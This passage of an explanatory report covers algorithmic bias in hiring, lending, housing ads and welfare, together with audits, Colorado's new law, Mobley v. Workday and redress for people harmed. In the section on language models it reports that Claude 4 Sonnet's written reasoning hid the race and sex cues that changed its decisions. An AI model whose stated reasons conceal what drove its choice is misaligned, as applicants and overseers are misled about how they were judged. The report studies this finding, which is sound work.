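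A city research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a different account. It reports that the pilot did well on its chosen measures and ended because the city council had concerns. I find the journalists' account more convincing because they published results for each group. But the city calculated those results for them, and it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

Amsterdam did much that other governments have not: it measured its caseworkers' bias, disclosed the model and stopped when the results were bad. It was less willing to listen to the Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients, which had called for the experiment to end in March 2022. The council considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. After the pilot, the city returned to a manual process that its own analysis had found biased against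 women and Dutch nationals.

### Meta's housing advertisements

In the Meta case, an outside reviewer checked the results against targets set in advance. The US Justice Department sued the company in June 2022, alleging that its system for delivering housing ads discriminated among Facebook users. Under a settlement the same month, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to stop offering housing advertisers targeting options related to protected traits, according to the Justice Department's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

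Meta also had to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Provides Settlement Update with Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices* (2023) explains that "variance" is the difference between the people eligible to see an advertisement and the people who see it. If women make up half of the eligible audience but 65% of the viewers, for example, the system should bring the two percentages closer together.

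The Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets that tightened in stages. By the end of 2023, the variance had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. The consultancy Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance. According to one of its reports, Guidehouse made its own calculation of each advertisement's variance and examined how much the results depended on the method of estimating race. In July 2023, Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that Guidehouse had confirmed the system met the first targets.

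These terms gave Meta much less discretion than companies have in most bias audits. Meta could not choose a flattering measure after seeing the results, and missing a target would have breached a court-approved settlement. Meta proposed the reviewer, Guidehouse, but the Justice Department had to consent to the choice.

The targets also had limits. For estimated race, they allowed larger variances in almost a fifth of advertisements. They compared an advertisement's viewers with its eligible audience, so an advertiser that chose a skewed audience could still produce a skewed result. They covered only housing advertisements in the United States, so they did not help the women in France who rarely saw Facebook's advertisements for mechanics.

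### Prompts and internal edits for language models

An employer that screens résumés with a language model can tell it not to discriminate. Earlier studies found that such instructions worked well in simple tests that left out details such as the employer's name and culture. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated the tests with more realistic prompts. They changed the names on real résumés to suggest a different race or sex, gave the model one of four anti-bias instructions, and asked whether to interview the candidate. In some tests they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

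In the simple version, the instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates below about two percentage points. With the extra details, gaps reached as much as 12 points, and Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11. When the prompt included Meta's description of itself, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed these gaps, but the gaps returned when the researchers told the models to be highly selective.

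Every significant gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. These gaps are still disparate treatment, since Title VII protects white people and men too. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either trait.

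Karvonen and Marks then tried editing the models' activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it reads. They fed each model examples that differed by race or sex and found the direction in which the average activations of the two groups differed. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction (with length 1), and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. For example, if the averages on the racial direction are 2 and 6, b is 4, and every résumé moves to 4, including one that started at 5.5. The researchers did this for race and sex at every layer of the model. The method doesn't require knowing an applicant's race or sex.

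The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the résumé showed no name but mentioned a historically Black college, even though the researchers had found the directions using different, artificial examples. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, three of the four edited models scored 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points lower, and Gemma-3 12B scored 3.7 points lower.

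The results are strong evidence against relying on a prompt, but weaker evidence that an edited model is ready for use. The tests covered only Black and white men and women as candidates, mostly without detailed job descriptions. An employer can edit an open model such as Gemma, but would have to ask the developer to edit most commercial models because it has no access to their activations. The models tested are also at least a year and a half old. The 2026 tests of GPT-5.4 with invented personas suggest that newer models still respond to demographic cues, but those tests involved everyday choices and did not try this correction. Removing the influence of race and sex also would not stop a model from penalising career breaks.

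### Owners, deadlines and withdrawal

Someone at the company has to be responsible for making these changes, with the power to delay a launch or switch off the tool. Otherwise, the data scientists may report a disparity, but the product team may decide that accuracy matters more and leave the software as it is. The person responsible also needs a deadline. Most of the algorithm auditors in the 2022 survey said companies would not commit to one. Meta's staged targets show that a company can accept both deadlines and numerical targets when a regulator insists. Until the fix is ready, an employer could have recruiters read the applications without seeing the scores.

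Developers should retest after every change that could affect decisions. Upstart tests for disparate impact before each model update. For a language model, even a new paragraph about the company's culture could matter, as Karvonen and Marks found, so an employer should test again after editing its prompt, changing the cut-off, adding a new type of job or adopting a new version of the underlying model. The test should also cover groups that the correction didn't target. Amsterdam could have noticed the effect on parents this way.

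Monitoring catches changes that nobody made deliberately, such as a shift in who applies. It should also cover what happens before people apply. Relman Colfax points out that equal approval rates shouldn't reassure a lender if its marketing has already screened out disadvantaged people.

The owner should decide before launch what result would lead to withdrawal, because it is much harder to abandon a tool after spending years on it. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that it is almost impossible to completely prevent discrimination by algorithms, and finds it a difficult question whether governments should use them to detect fraud at all. She suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud. The owner also needs a plan for what will replace a biased tool after withdrawing it. When Amsterdam went back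 to caseworkers, it promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

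## Redress for people who were harmed

When a developer corrects hiring software, only later applicants benefit. Suppose a tool recommended 200 of 1,000 men for interview, but only 100 of 1,000 equally qualified women, because it penalised career breaks for no good reason. The developer removes the penalty, and the next applicants get equal treatment. But about 100 women have already lost an interview, the employer has filled the jobs, and nobody has told the 900 rejected women about the penalty.

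Redress requires finding the people affected, telling them what happened, giving them reasons for the decisions that they can act on, reconsidering those decisions, compensating people for their losses and preventing a repeat. Skipping an early step usually makes the later ones fail. For example, a right to a fresh decision does little for an applicant who doesn't know that software influenced the first one.

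### Finding and telling the people affected

The most precise way to find the people who were harmed is to run the old applications through the corrected software and list everyone whose result changes. To do this, the employer needs the original applications, the scores and a record of which software version it was using. If some of these records are missing, it can still identify a wider group, such as every woman with a career break who applied while the penalty was in force. Many of those women would not have got an interview anyway, so the employer can use the wider list to notify people but not to decide who should be compensated.

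Applicants harmed by a biased hiring tool need to be told quickly. To bring a federal employment discrimination claim, they must usually file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days, or 300 in states with their own enforcement agency. Courts sometimes allow more time, but an applicant who learns about the bias two years later may have lost the claim.

A company has a reason not to notify people it rejected, since the notice could become evidence against it. Notice therefore often depends on a court or regulator. According to Bot Mutiny, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* preliminarily certified a group age discrimination claim in May 2025 so that applicants could hear about the case and join it.

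### What one applicant can detect

A single rejection is weak evidence that a hiring tool is biased, because a fair tool would be almost as likely to reject the same applicant. Suppose a woman thinks an employer's software is equally likely to be fair, recommending 20% of all applicants, or biased, recommending 20% of men but 10% of women. A fair tool would reject her 80% of the time and a biased one 90%. After one rejection, the probability that the tool is biased rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. Ten independent rejections by the same tool would raise it to 76%, but only if she could rule out every other explanation, such as a weak résumé.

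The employer's records are far more informative. If they show that the software recommended 200 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women, the gap between the two rates is 6.3 standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Individuals occasionally catch a crude rule. In 2020 iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, rejected an applicant who gave her real date of birth, then offered her an interview when she reapplied with a later one. The EEOC sued, alleging that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to more than 200 applicants and to invite them to reapply, without admitting wrongdoing. Her test worked because the alleged rule rejected everyone above a certain age. If the software had only halved her chances, she would probably have been rejected both times and found no sign of bias.

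Group claims make up for this weakness. In a class action, a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in a defined group, and their lawyers can use the court's powers to obtain the company's records. In federal age discrimination claims, each person has to opt in to the group, which is called a collective. Either way, the group can share the cost of a statistical expert, which might be more than one rejected applicant could recover. A regulator can often demand records before anyone sues, and can require changes that protect people who never complained.

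### Usable reasons and a fresh decision

A company can explain why it rejected a job applicant without giving her anything to dispute, for example by saying that "other candidates were a closer match". If it instead tells her that its software took off eight points for a gap in employment and that she missed the cut-off by five, she can reply that the dates are wrong or that the gap has nothing to do with the job.

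Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, called for reasons of this kind in a comment to Colorado's attorney general, published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill wrote that an affected person has to be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. The comment also asked for records of what human reviewers considered. Without those records, nobody could later tell a real review from a second look at the same score.

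Reconsideration must also result in a remedy. A lender can approve a loan it wrongly refused, but an employer has usually given the job to someone else. The employer could offer the applicant an interview for the next suitable vacancy, which is better than an apology but doesn't replace the months of pay she lost.

### How much to pay, and to whom

Compensation is difficult because most of the people a biased tool rejected would have been rejected anyway. In the example, the tool rejected 900 women, but only about 100 of them lost an interview because of the penalty. If one interview in five leads to a job, the women lost about 20 jobs. If each job was worth $10,000 more than they earned instead, the total loss was $200,000.

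The court or company could divide the $200,000 equally among all 900, who would get about $222 each. Or it could rescore the applications, identify the 100 women who should have had interviews, and pay them $2,000 each. Rescoring is fairer, but it needs better records and assumes that the corrected software would have made the right choices. Neither method identifies the 20 women who would have got jobs, because the interviews never took place.

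US law also limits what people can recover. In a disparate-impact case under Title VII, a court can award lost pay or order an employer to hire someone, but it can't award damages to compensate for distress or punish the employer. Those damages are available only for intentional discrimination.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed the first broad state law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. The original law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained that it created a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May 2026 and passed it by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House,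 and Polis had signed it by 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

| | 2024 act | 2026 act, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty, though existing discrimination law applies |
| Managing risk | Risk programmes and impact assessments | Developers tell deployers about known risks and limitations |
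| Notice | Before the decision, with detailed disclosures | Before the decision, and an explanation within 30 days of a bad outcome |
| Individual rights | Correct data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible | Correct data and get human review where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The right to human review therefore already existed. The main change was to remove the duties that would have applied before anyone was rejected.

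Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result. That is much broader than New York City's rule. An employer that weights the software's score and an interview at 40% each can avoid an audit in New York City but would have to notify applicants in Colorado.

After a rejection, the employer must describe in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can then ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. The applicant can correct factual errors in the data, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". For example, a woman could correct the dates of a career break but not any penalty the software applied for it. She also would not learn from these disclosures how the software treated other women.

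The act also excludes some systems that have drawn well-known complaints. Advertising doesn't count as a consequential decision, so the act doesn't cover job advertisements that reach mostly men. Activities relating to fraud-prevention technology don't count either, which might exclude software like Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, although the wording is unclear.

#### The unfinished rules

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The office published a draft in August 2026 and an interim revision on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still described the January date as an implementation deadline, so employers may have very little time between the final rules and the start of the law.

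The drafts go further than the statute. Seyfarth explains that applicants could obtain their scores and rankings in a form that lets them decide whether to seek a review, and the reviewer would have to be independent where feasible. The October draft also presumes that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and reached the same result. An employer could rebut this, for example by showing that its recruiter had independently examined substantial information.

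Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption "penalizes accuracy", because a careful recruiter may agree with the software for good reasons. Some will, but people often follow biased recommendations, and only the employer has evidence of how its recruiter decided, so it seems reasonable to make the employer produce it. The Chamber also wants a compliance period of at least 12 months. Consumer groups including EPIC have asked for stronger rules.

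#### The xAI lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, and the attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. The court's order also covers replacement legislation. As quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, it bars the attorney general from opening investigations into violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended. If the court hasn't ruled by January, the new rights will exist but be unenforceable for a time.

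Enforcement may be weak even afterwards. The law gives individuals no new right to sue. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee.

### Prevention or individual rights

Supporters of the change can argue that the new law requires things companies know how to do. An employer can tell whether it has sent an explanation within 30 days, but it can't be sure which tests and fairness measures a court would expect under a duty of "reasonable care" against discrimination. Individual rights also protect people whose complaint has nothing to do with belonging to a group. If the software rejected a man because it confused him with someone else, he has no discrimination claim, but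 he can ask for a correction.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as shifting attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That is accurate for individual outcomes, but the law doesn't require anyone to count outcomes by group, so a company could comply fully and never discover that its tool rejects women twice as often as men.

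The new law also puts most of the work on the person with the least information. A review protects only people who ask for one, and only after the harm, while prevention can protect everyone who applies, including people who never read the notice. Since the 2024 act never took effect, nobody knows how well its duties would have worked, and some companies might have produced impact assessments that changed nothing. These doubts are a better reason to write clearer preventive duties, with a defined test and a date, than to drop them.

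Starting the same day, California's privacy rules will require businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a person who can overturn them, Zweifel-Keegan explains. But the rules cover only larger businesses or those that handle a lot of data, and only software that substantially replaces human judgment. They also exempt some hiring tools that only assess ability and don't unlawfully discriminate. Colorado will therefore give applicants rights against more tools, though California may give them a stronger right against a few.

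### Whether human review corrects biased decisions

People correct software best when they have information it lacks. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores they saw wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families, including what the caller had said.

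Human review has worked less well in other cases. Doctors corrected very little of the bias in the 2019 health-care algorithm, and participants in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues largely copied the AI's racial preferences. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. It also warned that a reviewer's presence can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame from whoever chose it.

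These studies mainly concern routine use, not appeals. A reviewer considering an applicant's objection may look more carefully than a recruiter reading a list. Colorado's definition is meant to make this likely by requiring that the reviewer have training and the power to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the software's output.

Even good reviews may barely change a disparity. Suppose software wrongly rejects 200 qualified women and 100 qualified men. If 10% of each group ask for a review and reviewers reverse half of those rejections, 190 women and 95 men remain wrongly rejected. If men ask twice as often as women, only 90 men remain wrongly rejected, so women end up slightly worse off relative to men.

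The volume of requests is also a problem. An employer that interviews 20 of 1,000 applicants has 980 people who could request a review. At 15 minutes each, that is 245 hours of work, which many employers would probably argue isn't "commercially reasonable". Employers could make better use of the requests by looking for patterns in them. If most successful appeals come from people with career breaks, the employer should recheck everyone the software penalised for a career break, including those who didn't appeal.

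### *Mobley v. Workday*

Mobley's lawsuit tests whether people can bring a group claim against the developer. He sued in 2023 after rejections that sometimes came within minutes, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). The case now includes claims about race, sex, age and disability.

Judge Rita Lin issued the latest major ruling on those claims in June 2026. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law didn't cover out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs. She rejected this argument because the plaintiffs say Workday directed its conduct from its California headquarters. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that she called the argument "odd", since it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every state and country where an applicant lived.

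She also let a disability claim proceed, in which the plaintiffs allege that the software uses proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims.

Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only qualifications, not protected traits. That would rebut a claim that the software subtracts points for being over forty, but not a claim that it relies on proxies for protected traits. For example, software that treats employment gaps as relevant to an applicant's qualifications can still disadvantage disabled people.

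#### When a developer is the employer's agent

Title VII and the federal age and disability laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In 2024 the judge in Mobley v. Workday held that a developer can be an agent if employers delegate to it a job they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that it found workers for employers. The agent theory wouldn't cover every supplier. For example, it wouldn't cover the maker of a spreadsheet program that an employer uses to sort applicants, because the employer still decides whom to reject.

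The ruling decided only that the allegations, if true, could make Workday liable. The company now argues that recruiters made the decisions and that a court would have to examine, for each job, whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. If the judge agrees, thousands of people may be unable to sue together, and most could not afford to sue alone.

#### What remains unproved

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to refuse to certify the proposed classes and to break up the age-discrimination collective. Bot Mutiny's account of the filings lists three disputed features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built them, using different training data.

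This could be a serious obstacle, because a group claim needs a common practice. A disparity in Spotlight would be little evidence of one in Fetch. The plaintiffs might have a better chance with narrower groups, such as everyone scored by the same version of the same feature.

Workday also notes that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features did no harm. If employers without them rejected 98% of older applicants and employers with them rejected 99%, almost all applicants would report the same results, but the features would have halved an applicant's chance of success. Detecting that difference would require comparing rejection rates for comparable jobs.

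The plaintiffs lack data on ages and have no expert opinion on what caused the rejections. Sellers cites court filings that put the number of applications rejected through Workday's tools at about 1.1 billion, but AI did not necessarily score them all. No court has yet found that the software produced a disparity, that a disparity was unlawful, or that Workday acted as the agent of any particular employer. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

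### Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

An employer can't avoid liability for discrimination by using another company's software. It is harder to decide how much the developer should pay. Colorado's new law divides fault between the companies in state discrimination cases according to each one's share of the blame. The developer is liable only if the employer used the software in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for, and only to the extent that the software influenced the decision.

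Suppose a court finds that an applicant lost $50,000, and assigns 60% of the fault to the developer for the career-break penalty and 40% to the employer for ignoring a warning about it. The developer would owe $30,000 and the employer $20,000. The act doesn't itself make either company liable for the other's share, though existing law might. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the applicant could lose the $30,000.

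The act also voids contract terms that make one company cover another's liability for discrimination. Otherwise a large developer could require every customer to pay for its mistakes, and would have less reason to fix them. Companies can still buy insurance, which spreads the cost without passing it to a weaker partner.

Paying is only part of redress, and neither company can usually do the rest alone:

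| Step | Developer's part | Deployer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Find the people affected | Identify the faulty versions and the customers that used them | Search applications, scores and decisions |
| Tell them | Explain the fault to every customer | Write to the applicants |
| Give reasons | Show how each input changed the score | Explain the cut-off and any other grounds |
| Reconsider | Supply a corrected version for rescoring | Reopen the decision |
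| Compensate | Pay for faults in the design | Pay for faults in how it used the tool |
| Prevent a repeat | Correct the software for all customers | Change its settings and procedures |

Colorado requires developers to notify deployers of significant updates and to keep version records for three years, which should help with the first step. But it doesn't require a developer that discovers bias to trace the people earlier versions of its system rejected.

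### Two American settlements

Mary Louis, a Black woman with a government housing voucher, applied for a flat in Massachusetts and was rejected partly because of a score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. She and other renters sued in 2022. They said the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and unrelated debts but ignored vouchers, which guarantee landlords much of the rent. SafeRent argued that it wasn't the landlord, but in 2023 the judge let the main housing discrimination claim proceed.

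SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million, split roughly equally between the renters and their lawyers, and admitted no fault. The renters' share was for people in Massachusetts, and the settlement did not give anyone the home they had applied for. For five years, SafeRent must not give landlords anywhere in the country a score for applicants with vouchers unless an independent organisation has validated the score.

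In the other case, the student lender Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by Massachusetts's attorney general. She said the company had failed to test its lending models for disparate impact and that its use of the average default rate at an applicant's college had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. She also alleged that it had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and given inaccurate reasons for refusals. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to test its models, keep records and report to her office.

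A borrower could not easily have discovered the effect of the college default rate from one refusal letter, especially if the letter gave the wrong reason. The attorney general could demand the models and the records. But a settlement like this helps future applicants more than past ones unless it also requires the lender to find the people it refused and reconsider their applications.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

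The largest test of redress comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority's benefits office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Staff stopped their childcare benefits and demanded that they repay one or more full years of benefits, often over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many parents owed tens of thousands of euros. The office generally refused payment plans to parents it judged to have acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

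From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefits for risk, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring ones. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant was Dutch, and called this unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the reviewing staff weren't told why an application had scored as high-risk, so they couldn't tell whether the applicant's nationality had contributed to the score.

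Using nationality in the scores caused only part of the harm. The rule requiring full repayment was ruinous for Dutch-born parents too, and staff also chose some families for investigation without the model. Removing nationality from the scores would have spread the checks more fairly, but the penalty would have been just as harsh.

The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021. It had already promised each victim at least €30,000, and it later cancelled many debts and added payments of €2,000 to €10,000 for children. An early estimate put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. By 2025, almost 70,000 had applied for compensation and the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

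The lump sum was meant to avoid years of argument over individual losses. It overpaid some parents but fell far short for others, who had lost homes, jobs or marriages. Those parents had to prove the rest of their losses in a further procedure. Parents had to ask for help from the state that had accused them. Officials had to reconstruct old files, and thousands of parents were still waiting in 2025.

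Discrimination was also hard to prove in a single family's case, but group data helped. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed the Dutch benefits office's records and found that it had singled out parents of foreign origin more often than other parents. When such a parent complained, the institute therefore presumed discrimination, and the office had to show that it had acted for other reasons. A similar rule would help rejected job applicants. They could rely on an audit's figures for their group, and the employer would have to explain the individual decision.
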